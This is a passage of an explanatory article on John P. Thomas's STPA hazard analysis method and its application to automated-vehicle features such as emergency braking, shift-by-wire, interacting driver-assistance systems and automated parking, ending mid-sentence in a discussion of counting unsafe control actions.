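# John P. Thomas and STPA hazard analysis for automated vehicles

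## Who Thomas is and how STPA works, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the ways a system could cause harm, ideally during its design. Engineers have applied it to spacecraft, nuclear plants, radiation-therapy machines and cars. It covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts, because a car that brakes hard on an empty road can injure people even when every sensor, chip and brake pad works. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor, devised the theory of accidents behind the method. John P. Thomas, her former doctoral student, developed much of the formal structure of its steps and has worked with carmakers to apply it to features that brake, steer or park the car.

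Thomas worked as an engineer in aerospace, cars, defence and telecoms before he went back to university. He returned because of problems that kept recurring in large systems, according to his MIT staff profile, *Dr. John P. Thomas*. He finished his doctorate in 2013, later worked at MIT as a postdoctoral researcher, instructor and research scientist, and now directs its Engineering Systems Laboratory. He also sits on committees that write safety standards, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and SAE J3187. The profile lists Ford, General Motors and Google under past industry experience, without dates or duties, but other documents give some details. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) reports work he did with General Motors engineers on self-parking. Four Ford engineers commented on drafts of the *STPA Handbook*, the free manual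 by Leveson and Thomas (2018). In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) lists three people at Google as partners in a trial of his newer approach to the method's last step.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Thomas (2013) began his case for STPA in his dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, by arguing that engineers had become very good at preventing accidents from failed parts. Most major accidents, he argued, now came from unexpected interactions among parts that worked as designed. He gives no count in the opening chapter to support "most", but it is easy to show that such accidents happen.

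Thomas often returns to the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. Its legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration, which was within their design limits, and sent the computer a brief touchdown signal, as they were supposed to. The computer then shut down the descent engines, as specified for a landing, but the probe was still about 40 metres up and hit the ground at 50 miles an hour. Leveson and Thomas add that the software engineers had started this software early to spread the load on the processor, and nobody had written the expected false signals into its requirements. They also describe a less serious case, in which a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as happened when customers took the cars on ferries.

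Software makes accidents of this kind more likely because it carries out even flawed instructions and does not wear out or break. Older methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through the failures that could produce it, do not prompt the analyst to look for parts that cause harm by doing their job. The lander's safety assessment relied on such methods, according to Thomas, and it missed a requirement that seems obvious in hindsight: the software must not cut the engines unless a landing signal is active.

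An analyst can write "computer cuts engines too early" into a fault tree, but someone has to think of it first. The cases support the dissertation's modest claim that older methods "easily overlook" unsafe requirements, but not the stronger claim in Leveson's introduction to the *Handbook* that those methods cannot identify them.

The argument also doesn't show that part failures no longer matter. Thomas says they cause a smaller share of accidents because the older methods work so well against them, which is a reason to keep using those methods. STPA covers part failures too. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) tells students that the framework works with or without failures.

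STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's model, which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller, human or computer, sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback to build a process model, which is the information it treats as true about the process and its surroundings, and chooses its next command based on that model. In the lander's case, the process model had the value "on the ground" while the lander was in the air. Thomas borrows four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: the controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it and a model of it. When an accident happens, at least one of these was missing or inadequate, and STPA is a procedure for identifying in advance which one it could be.

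### The four steps, on an emergency brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is near and the driver has not reacted. It is simple enough to show all four steps. The AEB details below are illustrative, but the losses, hazards and sentence patterns come from Thomas's *Introduction to STPA* (2020), which uses adaptive cruise control in its own worked diagram.

In **step 1**, the team defines the purpose of the analysis by deciding which losses it wants to prevent. Thomas's automotive list has four: death or serious injury, damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it, failure to provide transport, and loss of customer satisfaction. He includes the last two because he counts as a loss anything the stakeholders find unacceptable. The team then names the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. A hazard must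 be something the designers can control, so a child running into the road doesn't count. Thomas's first hazard, H-1, is "Vehicle does not maintain safe distance from nearby objects". The others are entering a dangerous area, exceeding safe limits of speed or force for the surroundings, and exposing occupants to harm such as fire. The team then turns each hazard into a requirement to prevent it. For H-1, the requirement is that the vehicle must maintain a safe distance from nearby objects.

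In **step 2**, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what. For AEB, the driver is at the top, the AEB computer is below, and the brakes and the rest of the vehicle are at the bottom. The driver can switch the feature on or off and can also brake directly. The computer sends a brake command and receives the vehicle's speed, the distance to objects ahead and the position of the brake pedal. Even in this small diagram, two controllers can command the same brakes, which raises a design question.

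Thomas starts such diagrams with little detail and then refines them. One of his, for a self-driving test car, begins by showing programme managers, route planners, safety drivers and the vehicle each as a single box. Two levels further down, the vehicle's software is divided into perception, prediction, planning and control.

The driver's place in the diagram depends on the SAE level, which rates how much of the driving a system does on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 the human drives (AEB counts as level 0 because it intervenes only briefly). Level 1 automates either steering or speed, and level 2 automates both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system drives under set conditions, and the human must take over on request. MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) considers this arrangement unreliable. A level 4 system needs no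 human to take over within its set conditions, and a level 5 system can drive anywhere.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** For every command in the diagram, the team asks four questions. Could it cause a hazard to withhold the command, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or apply it too long? For the brake command the answers might read:

- The AEB computer does not provide the brake command while a collision is imminent and the driver is not braking [H-1].
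- The AEB computer provides the brake command while the road ahead is clear and another vehicle is close behind [H-1].
- The AEB computer provides the brake command too late for the car to stop short of the object [H-1].
- The AEB computer stops providing the brake command while the car is still closing on the object [H-1].

The label at the end of each line links it to a hazard, and through that hazard to a loss. Each line also becomes a constraint on the computer. For example, the computer must provide the brake command when a collision is imminent and the driver is not braking.

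**Step 4, the last, is to identify loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why an unsafe control action might occur and how a correct command could fail to take effect. For example, the camera might miss a pedestrian against low sun, or the computer might command full braking but the tyres slide on ice. These scenarios lead to design changes, test cases, procedures or training.

### What the dissertation added

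In 2013 analysts had a list of ways in which a command could be unsafe, but they filled it in from experience. Thomas called this ad hoc and gave the unsafe control action a formal definition. It has four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co):

- SC is the source controller, here the AEB computer.
- T is the type, either *provided* or *not provided*.
- CA is the control action, here the brake command.
- Co is the context, a set of conditions, each pairing one variable with one value ("driver braking: no").

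The combination is hazardous only if it can lead to one of the hazards from step 1. The formal version has two types of unsafe control action, while the taught method uses four questions. Thomas covers timing by asking whether the command would be hazardous in each context if given too early or too late, and he covers duration by treating "stop braking" as a separate command.

Splitting the context into variables and values makes safety requirements more specific. An engineer can do little with a requirement that a space station's robotic arm must not capture a vehicle "too early". If the analyst has to name a variable and a value, the requirement becomes that the arm must not capture the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on, which an engineer can build. The analyst can also use the variables to identify what information the controller needs. If "driver braking" appears in a hazardous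 context, the AEB computer needs a signal from the brake pedal.

Once the variables and values exist, a program can list every combination, and the engineers only strike out the harmless ones. Write HP for "providing the command in this context causes a hazard", HNP for "not providing it causes a hazard", and R for "the controller must provide it". Safe requirements then have to satisfy two rules in every context:

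HP ⇒ not R

HNP ⇒ R

If HP and HNP are both true in some context, no R can satisfy both rules, which means the controller has no safe option there. The program can flag this conflict before anyone has written code. An obvious example for AEB is an object ahead with a truck close behind. Braking violates H-1 at the rear, and not braking violates it at the front. Thomas usually changes the design to avoid the dilemma, in this case perhaps by making the vehicle brake earlier and more gently.

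His largest worked example is a valve that isolates a steam generator in a nuclear plant. Four conditions, each with two possible values, gave 16 contexts, and in seven of them both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that those seven "may not have been analyzed" in earlier safety analyses of the valve. This is better evidence for the tables than his simpler examples, though the finding is tentative and the plant was a generalised version of a real design.

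### Keeping the tables small

An obvious objection is that the number of contexts grows quickly. With n two-valued conditions there are 2ⁿ contexts, so a fifth condition takes the valve's 16 to 32. AEB easily has five conditions: whether the car is moving, whether something is in its path, whether the driver is braking, whether a vehicle is close behind, and whether the road is slippery. The team has to judge each context twice, once for giving the command and once for withholding it, which makes 64 judgements for a single command. Any of the five conditions may also be unknown to the computer. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas adds "unknown" as a value for each variable in his train-door example. Doing the same here would give 3⁵, or 243, contexts.

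The dissertation describes several ways to limit the number of rows. The simplest is to merge rows in which a variable makes no difference. If the car is stopped, withholding the brake command causes no collision with an object ahead, whatever the other four conditions are, so 16 of the 32 contexts become one row. Merging shrinks Thomas's table for failing to open a train door from 16 rows to six. He also keeps the variables abstract for as long as possible. Fire, smoke and toxic gas all become "emergency", because the door has to open for any of them, and speed becomes "moving" or "stopped". The values must still cover every case, so "open" and "closed" are not enough for a door that can also be half open.

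For bigger tables, the engineers can write rules and have software fill in the rows. One rule in the valve example is that closing the valve while the backup cooling is inadequate risks overheating the reactor, and it marks eight rows. Thomas reports tables with hundreds of rows built from a few such rules.

None of this helps with a variable that nobody thought of. If the team forgets that the car may be towing a trailer, the table will still have all 32 rows, but none will include the trailer. Thomas concedes that the method still depends on the analyst to pick the relevant variables, and he suggests using the hazards as a guide for deriving them. So the tables are useful, but they are complete only for the variables that people listed.

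### The newer way of building scenarios

Step 4 stayed unstructured for longer. Analysts took a diagram of the control loop labelled with possible causes (sensor faults, delays, conflicting commands) and looked for ones that fitted. Users told Thomas that step 3 worked well but step 4 felt ad hoc. In response, he developed a method that generates the scenarios from the unsafe control action itself. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) explains the method for newcomers, but trials date back to 2016, and the four classes it is based on already appear in the *Handbook*. Thomas added fixed wording for each class and a set order for the work.

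The classes follow the order of the control loop, starting at the controller. The examples below apply them to the case in which AEB fails to brake before a collision. The causes are illustrative, and none of them involves a failed part.

| Class | Fixed pattern | Possible cause in AEB |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The input shows an imminent collision, and the computer does not command braking | Designers told the software to ignore stationary objects at high speed |
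| 2. Feedback | A collision is imminent, and the input does not show it | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
| 3. Control path | The computer commands braking, and the brakes do not receive the command | Another feature's command takes priority |
| 4. Controlled process | The brakes receive the command, and the car does not slow down enough | The tyres slide on ice |

The team writes these broad scenarios first and looks for solutions straight away. Only then does it refine the scenarios with more design detail, asking of each one what could cause it with a failure and what could cause it without, and look for solutions again. The quick way to refine is to ask the people who know the system, which in one real project took under 15 minutes for a class 1 scenario. A more rigorous way takes the controller apart into its responsibilities, decision rules, process model, interpretation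 of inputs, operating modes and other inputs, and asks how each could explain the unsafe command. (Thomas has a separate model for human controllers.)

Thomas acknowledges that the new process has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he does not know whether it takes longer to perform. He lists 14 applications, four of them to automated driving or driver assistance, and reports that every one turned up scenarios that people had previously overlooked. That is encouraging, but the slides do not give the number of scenarios or their severity, and Thomas or people working with him at MIT carried out much of the work. Almost any second look at a complicated system would also turn up something new, so a fairer test would give two comparable teams the same system and the same number of hours, with one team using the old step 4 and the other using the new one.

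## Analysing vehicle features during design and when they are combined

Adding a missing requirement costs little before a feature is built. In *An Integrated Approach to Requirements Development and Hazard Analysis* (2015), Thomas, Sgueglia and colleagues argued that engineers often discover the subtle problems in cars later, at integration, in testing or after production has begun, and that the cost of a fix rises exponentially with the delay. They proposed starting STPA before anyone has written the requirements and refining the analysis along with the design.

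### A gear selector without a cable

They tried this on shift-by-wire. In an older automatic car, a cable connects the gear lever to the gearbox. With shift-by-wire, the selector sends an electronic signal to a computer, which commands the gearbox, so the driver depends on software to shift into Park.

The researchers used a generic but realistic design and analysed it in two iterations, adding detail in the second. A simplified, illustrative version of such a design shows what each level contributes. The first diagram needs only three boxes: the driver, the shift computer and the vehicle. Asking how each command could cause a hazard already gives results:

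- The shift computer provides the Reverse command while the car is moving forward at speed.
- The shift computer does not provide the Park command when the driver has selected Park and is leaving the car.

Neither line depends on how the selector senses the driver's hand, so the team can turn both into requirements before choosing any parts. The team also has to decide early whether, when the driver selects Park at 50 km/h, the computer should refuse, wait until the car has slowed down, or shift into Neutral.

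The second diagram shows what is inside the boxes of the first. It might include the actuator that moves the gearbox, a sensor that reports the position reached, and the display that tells the driver which gear is engaged. The two unsafe control actions still apply, but the team can now look for their causes and examine commands that the first diagram left out. Suppose the display shows "P" as soon as the computer has sent the Park command. If the actuator stops halfway, the driver sees "P" and gets out, and the car rolls away. To prevent this, the display must show the gearbox's actual position. The team could hardly have written that requirement from the first diagram, which had neither a display nor a position sensor.

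Designs keep changing after the first analysis, and few teams could repeat the whole of STPA each time. Thomas and colleagues reported that engineers could check a change for new hazards immediately without starting again. Sgueglia proposed a procedure for this in his 2015 MIT master's thesis, *Managing design changes using safety-guided design for a safety critical automotive system*, which Leveson supervised. He combined STPA with requirements traceability, which means recording where each requirement came from and which parts of the design fulfil it. The two fit together well because STPA already links its results to the hazards.

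Suppose the team decides that the computer should shift into Park automatically when the driver opens the door. The losses and hazards stay the same. The control structure gains an input from the door switch, so the team revisits its results for the Park command and adds "door open" to the context. It finds a new unsafe control action, in which the computer provides the Park command when the door is open and the car is still rolling. Some drivers open the door to look at the kerb while reversing. A faulty door switch becomes a new loss scenario. The team does not need to revisit its results for the Reverse command unless they are linked to the change.

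An engineer can only follow links that someone has recorded. On the Mars Polar Lander, an engineer tracing the decision to start the landing software early would have found the false touchdown signals only if a document had connected the two. Sgueglia showed that his procedure was feasible for a shift-by-wire system and suggested that it could save time, but one demonstration cannot show how much time the procedure saves or how many side effects it misses.

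### Three features that share the brakes and the engine

Automatic Park also gives the gearbox a source of commands besides the driver. Cars have many such overlaps, often between features that separate teams developed without much coordination. Placke (2014) extended STPA to deal with these overlaps in *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, a master's thesis that Leveson and Thomas supervised. Placke, Thomas and Suo (2015) then presented the work to car engineers in *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA*. The idea grew out of spaceflight research. Placke and colleagues cite earlier work by Ishimatsu, Leveson and others on how multiple controllers contribute to hazards.

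Their case study combined Auto Hold, Engine Idle Stop and Adaptive Cruise Control. Auto Hold keeps the brakes on after the car stops, so the driver can take their foot off the pedal. Engine Idle Stop switches the engine off at a standstill and restarts it when the car needs to move. Adaptive Cruise Control keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, and some versions can also stop the car and start it moving again. The table gives a simplified version of each feature, with an example of an unsafe control action.

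| Feature | Commands | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Hold | Hold the brakes, release the brakes | Releases the brakes on a slope while the engine is not driving the wheels |
| Engine Idle Stop | Stop the engine, restart the engine | Does not restart the engine when the car has to move out of danger |
| Adaptive Cruise Control | Accelerate, brake | Commands acceleration while an object is close ahead |

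Three features with two commands each have only 2³ = 8 joint commands, which an engineer could check by hand. With four commands each, they have 4³ = 64. The analyst has to judge each joint command in every context. In *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016), a study by other researchers, the process model for a single adaptive cruise controller has 72 combinations of values. With that many contexts, 64 joint commands would require 4,608 judgements. A fourth feature with four commands would raise the total to 18,432, even if it added no new conditions.

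Much of the table in the cruise control study was redundant, and the researchers cut its 72 combinations to 12 and then to 6. But a condition that makes no difference to one controller may be critical for another. For example, whether the engine is running might be left out of the table for the cruise control's brake command, but it matters a great deal for Auto Hold. In slides that use an aircraft example, Thomas (2020) called the brute-force approach "Not a good approach" and recommended working from an abstract level down to the details.

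Placke's method starts from the unsafe control actions that analysts have already found for each feature separately. Each includes a command and a context, so the analyst can look for ways the other features might create that context or trigger that command. Placke and colleagues report that the method efficiently identifies potential conflicts without listing or individually analysing every scenario.

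The first row of the table shows how such a search could work. Releasing the brakes on a slope is unsafe while the engine is not driving the wheels. Engine Idle Stop creates exactly that context whenever it switches the engine off. The analyst then asks what makes Auto Hold release the brakes. Suppose its designers chose two triggers: the driver presses the accelerator, or the cruise control commands acceleration. The following sequence is then possible on a hill:

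1. The cruise control stops the car behind another vehicle.
2. Auto Hold keeps the brakes on, and Engine Idle Stop switches the engine off.
3. The vehicle ahead pulls away, and the cruise control commands acceleration.
4. Auto Hold releases the brakes before the engine has restarted.
5. The car rolls back towards the vehicle behind it.

Each feature has done what its own team specified. A test of Auto Hold and the cruise control with the engine running would not reveal the problem.

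One solution is to put the commands in a safe order. Engine Idle Stop must restart the engine when the cruise control commands acceleration, and Auto Hold must keep the brakes on until the engine delivers enough torque to hold the car on the slope. Engine Idle Stop therefore needs the cruise control's command, and Auto Hold needs a torque signal. Thomas used a similar solution in his train-door example. If an emergency occurs while the train is moving, passengers move to other cars while it stops, and the doors open only after it has stopped.

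Hill-start assist, which briefly holds the brakes when a car sets off on a slope, follows a similar rule. It normally releases the brakes once the drive torque is sufficient or the hold period runs out, according to the explainer *Hill-Start Assist*. A similar time limit here would bring the hazard back if the engine took too long to restart. Without a limit, a car whose engine never restarted would sit in its lane with the brakes on. The team would have to analyse the solution as carefully as the original features, and would probably add a warning to the driver.

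Placke found conflicts among the three features that would "prohibit their successful operation in the field". This is good evidence that the method can find important problems, but weaker evidence that engineers need it to do so, since many cars on sale combine similar features and their makers must have resolved such conflicts somehow. Placke and colleagues also say that the method scales to large systems with many controllers, but three features are a small test of that.

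### What the shortcut can miss

A search that starts from the separate analyses depends on their quality. If the Auto Hold team assumes that the engine is always running, "engine off" will not appear in any of its contexts, and the analyst may never look at Engine Idle Stop. The search might also leave out a command that seems safe in every context when considered alone.

Features can also interfere through the physics of the car without sending contradictory commands. For example, if one feature brakes while another steers, together they may demand more grip than the tyres have. *Investigating and Coordinating Safety-critical Feature Interactions in Automotive Systems Using Simulation* (2017) describes another way to look for such problems, by simulating the features separately and then together, using more than one physical variable. Unlike a list of commands, simulation can show how large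 an effect is, but it needs a model of the car and covers only the situations that someone runs.

Features may also leave a gap in which none of them gives a necessary command. The cruise control might stop braking at a standstill because its designers expect Auto Hold to take over, while Auto Hold waits for a signal that never comes. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024), an MIT doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, extends STPA to check for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority between controllers. It uses an algorithm based on abstraction to keep the number of combinations manageable. Kopeikin applied the extension to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This supports the extension, though it was again a second analysis of the same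 system.

The studies of shift-by-wire and the three car features are case studies by people who developed STPA or studied with its developers, and they do not measure an effect on crashes. Thomas lists a blind test of several hazard analysis methods among the applications of his formal method, but that test was on a nuclear plant's coolant injection system.

### Suo's tool

Even a good list of conflicts is hard to keep up to date by hand, so Suo and Thomas built a software tool. They presented a prototype in 2014, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe in *XSTAMPP*. Users entered hazards and drew the control structure, and the program generated blank context tables for them to fill in. It saved the results in a standard file format that other programs could use.

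Suo (2016), in *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA*, went on to generate requirements from the completed tables and applied the tool to a vehicle with multiple features. Before it writes a requirement, the program simplifies the results logically, much as Thomas merged rows in his tables. In the hill example, with T for "the engine delivers enough torque" and A for "the cruise control is active", two hazardous contexts for releasing the brakes become one:

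(not T and A) or (not T and not A) = not T

The requirement becomes "do not release the brakes on a slope without enough torque", which is easier to read than two separate rules and covers the same unsafe control actions. The tool produces such requirements in a formal language that a computer can execute.

Suo also used it to check whether the engineers had resolved the conflicts between features, and to identify which decisions the design teams had to make together. In the hill example, the brake team cannot decide alone how much torque is enough, because that depends on what the engine team can deliver and measure. Even if the analysis found no new hazard, managers at a carmaker could use it to see which teams need to meet.

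Some conflicts are between safety and usefulness. Thomas's generated requirements for train doors separate what the controller must do for safety from what it must do to be useful, and he proposed automatic checks for conflicts between the two. Such checks matter for cars too, because a car that never released its brakes would meet the torque requirement but could not be driven. Suo's tool was a proof of concept that helped identify unsafe control actions but not their causes, so it could confirm that the written rules were consistent without showing whether a torque sensor would respond in time.

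### An open analysis of a self-driving platform

Outsiders can rarely examine a carmaker's hazard analysis, because companies keep them confidential. But in 2019 Codethink, a British software company that worked with Thomas on a self-driving software platform, announced AV-STPA, an open-source project that published the analysis and a history of its changes. Codethink believed this was the first public effort to document detailed system-level safety requirements for anyone to review and reuse. Thomas presented findings at that year's STAMP workshop at MIT, which about 400 people attended.

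In a speaker biography for Open Source Summit + Embedded Linux Conference Europe (2019), Codethink engineer Shaun Mooney said the aim was a base set of safety requirements that would apply widely to all autonomous vehicles. Codethink argued that most of the analysis would transfer because STPA starts from the general case. This is plausible for losses, hazards and broad constraints such as keeping a safe distance, but less so for loss scenarios, many of which depend on a particular sensor, computer or braking system.

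Codethink described the published material as "incomplete and not perfect" and invited experts to improve it. trustable's *av-stpa* repository was still online in 2024, but it was a work in progress, some way from a set of requirements that a carmaker could adopt. Codethink continued to use STPA, and Albertella later described how the company applied it to other software-intensive systems and fed the results into its engineering process.

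### Robotaxis at a dark intersection

The problem of multiple controllers now extends to whole fleets. In December 2025, a power cut and disruption to wireless communication in San Francisco left Waymo robotaxis stationary, blocking several intersections. Pimentel and Guska (2026) used the incident as the starting point for an STPA study, *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, which they presented at that year's MIT workshop. Both work at the consultancy Omnex, outside Thomas's group.

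They first modelled one vehicle with one remote operator, who takes direction from the fleet operator. They then modelled N vehicles and M remote operators connected by a wireless network. The larger model matters because one car can sensibly wait at a dead traffic light, but twenty waiting cars can block an ambulance. If each of the twenty cars can either wait or proceed, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) combinations of choices, not counting those of pedestrians and other drivers.

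Pimentel and Guska counted congestion and blocking emergency responders as losses, along with crashes and hitting pedestrians. They also added a category of "inadequate control actions" to cover poor performance as well as danger, although Thomas's list of losses already includes failure to provide transport. Their loss scenarios include power and wireless outages, slow communication and overloaded remote operators. One blackout could cause several of these at once, because remote operators would have to help many stranded cars over a failing network.

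Some of their results are still too vague to build from. For example, they list "Timid driving behavior" as an unsafe control action, but this includes neither a command nor a context. In Thomas's form, it might read: "The vehicle's computer does not provide the proceed command when the traffic lights are dark, the intersection is clear and an emergency vehicle is waiting behind." Engineers could then ask what the computer needs to detect and which car should move first.

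Pimentel and Guska envisage protocols for the cars to negotiate their movements collectively, but have not yet developed them. Such negotiation would depend on wireless communication, which failed in the incident that prompted the study, so Pimentel and Guska require fallback rules for when an expected reply does not arrive. Those rules will need the same joint analysis, because every car in the fleet may switch to them at once.

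## Analysing what a driver may do with an automated feature

The driver of a partly automated car is a controller too, and the car's design can make a driver's mistakes more or less likely. Thomas's staff profile at MIT describes systems that "inadvertently induce human error" through clumsy automation or mode confusion. Mode confusion means being wrong about which mode a system is in, and so about what it will do next. Even if an investigator blames the driver for a resulting accident, other drivers will face the same problem until the maker changes the design.

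Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, called cars a challenging problem because they combine complex automation with drivers who get no training in it. Airline pilots train on their aircraft's automation, but someone can buy a car with automated steering and drive it home without opening the manual. Casner (2019), in *What Do We Tell Drivers*, argued that airlines reached their near-zero crash rate only after a concerted effort to teach pilots about the automation, themselves and how the two work as a team. Casner proposed standards for what drivers of partly automated cars should know.

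Training doesn't solve the whole problem, though. In the same talk, Thomas analysed Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot raised the nose at low speed with the engines idling and expected the autothrottle, which controls engine power, to "wake up" and add thrust, but it was in a mode called HOLD, in which it would not. The pilot had called out that the flight director, a guidance display, was off, and assumed the other pilot had switched it off. If both pilots' flight directors had been off, the autothrottle would have left HOLD. Thomas recommended more training on the autothrottle's limits, but also more consistent mode changes and a clear indication of when its low-speed protection was available.

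His best car example is a gear selector that springs back to the same position after every shift, so the driver cannot tell from the lever which gear is engaged. The US road safety regulator NHTSA found the design "not intuitive", with poor feedback that made it easier to select the wrong gear. The unsafe control action is getting out when the car is not in Park. Thomas pointed out that the Audi A8 had a similar selector, but its software applied the parking brake if the driver got out, which works even when the driver is mistaken about the gear. The comparison supports his claim that design can both induce errors and protect people from them, but it does not show what share of crashes begins with such errors.

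### A model of the driver

The standard STPA control loop applies to people as well as computers, but it does little to help analysts explain why a person would do something unsafe. According to the publication list of his group at MIT, Thomas developed a more detailed model of the human controller from his dissertation work, and Megan France, then a master's student, evaluated it on automated parking. They called the extension "Engineering for Humans". France wrote in her 2017 thesis under Leveson, *Engineering for humans*, that earlier attempts to add such guidance had not produced a widely accepted, easy-to-use method.

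The model divides the driver's thinking into beliefs, updates to those beliefs, and the choice of an action. The beliefs make up the driver's process model and fall into three kinds. The examples and prompts below come from the parking study by Green and colleagues.

| Belief about | Example of a false belief while parking | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the automation | The parking feature is on, when it is off | Automatic mode changes, ignored commands, phases of operation |
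| The behaviour of the automation | The computer is reacting properly and will brake | Behaviour in other modes, the driver's past experience |
| The environment | Nothing is in the way, or the obstacle is not on the car's path | Changes in the surroundings, similar places in the past |

A driver can also be aware that they don't know something. A driver who believes there is no pedestrian behind the car may keep reversing, while one who realises they haven't looked may stop and check.

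After listing the false beliefs, the analyst asks how the driver could have formed them. Perhaps the car gave no feedback, or the driver missed it or misread it. The analyst then supposes instead that the driver's beliefs are correct and asks why the driver might still choose badly. The driver might not know that a control is available, might prefer another one, or might have a competing goal, such as getting out of the way of traffic.

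The analysis is meant to explain why an unsafe action could seem appropriate at the time. France and Thomas (2017) demonstrated this in *Engineering for Humans* by examining how the pilots of Air France flight 447, which stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, controlled the aircraft's pitch. Such an analysis should not stop at "pilot error", because that does not identify anything an engineer could redesign.

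### A parking car that does not stop

Green and colleagues worked through one unsafe control action in detail: "Driver does not brake when auto-parking and computer doesn't react to an obstacle". To avoid it, the driver needs to know whether the parking feature is on, whether the computer is reacting appropriately, and whether an obstacle is in the car's path. The study describes several ways this can go wrong. The remedies suggested here are examples.

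**The driver does not notice a mode change.** The feature switches itself off while the driver is looking over their shoulder, and the driver still thinks it is on. In a related example Thomas gave in 2018, the driver briefly grabs the steering wheel, doesn't realise that this has switched the feature off, and then fails to steer. For a driver looking backwards, a sound or a vibration in the seat would be a better warning than a light on the dashboard. Better still, the computer could protect even a driver who missed the warning by stopping the car before switching itself off and keeping the brakes on until the driver presses the pedal.

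The wording of the unsafe control action doesn't quite fit this scenario, because a car whose parking feature has switched off is no longer "auto-parking". An analyst who followed the wording strictly might leave the scenario out. Green and colleagues also give a version without that phrase, which applies whether the feature is on or has switched off.

**The driver notices the change but misunderstands it.** Suppose a chime sounds and the steering symbol turns grey. The driver wrongly concludes that the computer has stopped steering but will still brake. A louder chime would not help, because the driver heard the first one. The car should display an instruction, such as "Brake now: automatic parking is off". The designers could also make all the automated functions switch off together, so the driver never has to work out which ones are still on. Thomas's recommendation for consistent mode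 changes on the Asiana aircraft follows the same principle.

A driver may know that the feature is on, that an obstacle is in the way and that the computer has not reacted yet, and still not brake. Green and colleagues suggest three explanations. The driver may not know that the brake pedal works while the feature is on, may try to switch the feature off instead, or may still be waiting for the computer to act.

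Waiting can be sensible, since a driver who braked at every obstacle before the computer could respond would have little use for the feature. But it is hard to tell when the computer is late. Suppose the car reverses at 5 km/h, about 1.4 metres per second, and normally starts braking half a metre from an obstacle. A driver who waits until that point has about 0.36 seconds (0.5 / 1.4) before the collision, which is too little time for most people to notice the problem and press the pedal. If the car normally started braking two metres away, the driver would have about 1.4 seconds.

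A good remedy is therefore to make the car slow down early and at a consistent distance, so that the driver can tell when it has not responded. For the other two explanations, the brake pedal should always stop the car and cancel the feature, and the off switch should also bring the car to a stop. An analysis that looked only for mode confusion would miss these changes, because the driver in this scenario has no false belief to correct.

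### Four parking systems compared

Green and colleagues used the same approach to compare four designs. Each design after the first automates everything the previous one does and something more. Designs 2a and 2b are both SAE level 2, and the letters only distinguish them from each other.

| Design | What the computer adds | Driver UCAs | Computer UCAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steering | 42 | 5 | 47 |
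| Level 2a | Braking | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Level 2b | Shifting and acceleration | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Level 3 | Detecting and responding to objects and events | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The computer's count grows from 5 to 28 because it gives more commands, and each command can be unsafe in several ways. The driver's count hardly changes, because the driver still supervises the computer at level 2 and can still intervene at level 3. According to MIT's summary of the report to General Motors, the total is 50% higher for highly automated designs. That is about right for level 3, where the total is 53% higher than at level 1, but at level 2b it is 40% higher.

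The driver totals also understate how much the driver's job changes. Designs 2b and 3 share 32 unsafe control actions (UCAs) by the driver. Design 3 adds 12, for a total of 44, and drops six of 2b's. The computer's 28 UCAs are the same in both designs. In the analysis, giving the computer the job of watching for obstacles therefore added new UCAs only for the driver.

In design 2b the computer never responds to obstacles, so the driver must brake for all of them. At level 3 the driver has to brake only when the computer fails to, so the driver must judge the computer's response as well as the obstacle. The driver can also interfere with a correct response, for example by pressing the accelerator because the car has stopped for a child the driver cannot see.

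The same thing happens between the less automated designs. Level 1 has 42 driver UCAs and Level 2a has 41, but they share 35, so seven disappear and six new ones appear. Between 2a and 2b, 11 disappear and eight appear, which brings the total to 38. The team would therefore have a different set of mistakes to design against at each level, but a manager who saw only the totals might conclude that the driver's task had become slightly easier.

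Partial automation can also mislead drivers about what the car will do. Designs 2a and 2b brake as part of the parking manoeuvre but do not brake for obstacles. A driver who has repeatedly felt the car stop itself while parking could reasonably expect it to stop for a bollard. Thomas discussed a similar gap in the Volvo XC60. After an incident with one of these cars, Volvo explained that City Safety was standard but pedestrian detection was part of a separate package. Thomas gave the package's price as $3,000 in his slides and added that it would probably not have helped, because the driver had accelerated. Few drivers would be likely to learn of either limitation by watching the car brake in traffic.

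The counts do not show that the level 3 design is more dangerous, because a count of UCAs does not measure risk. It gives the same weight to a scraped bumper and a crushed pedestrian, and to a mistake that drivers make every week and one they may never make. Suppose one design has two UCAs, each of which causes an injury once in 100,000 parking manoeuvres, and another has ten, each of which does so once in 10 million. The second design has five times as many UCAs but causes a twentieth of the injuries:

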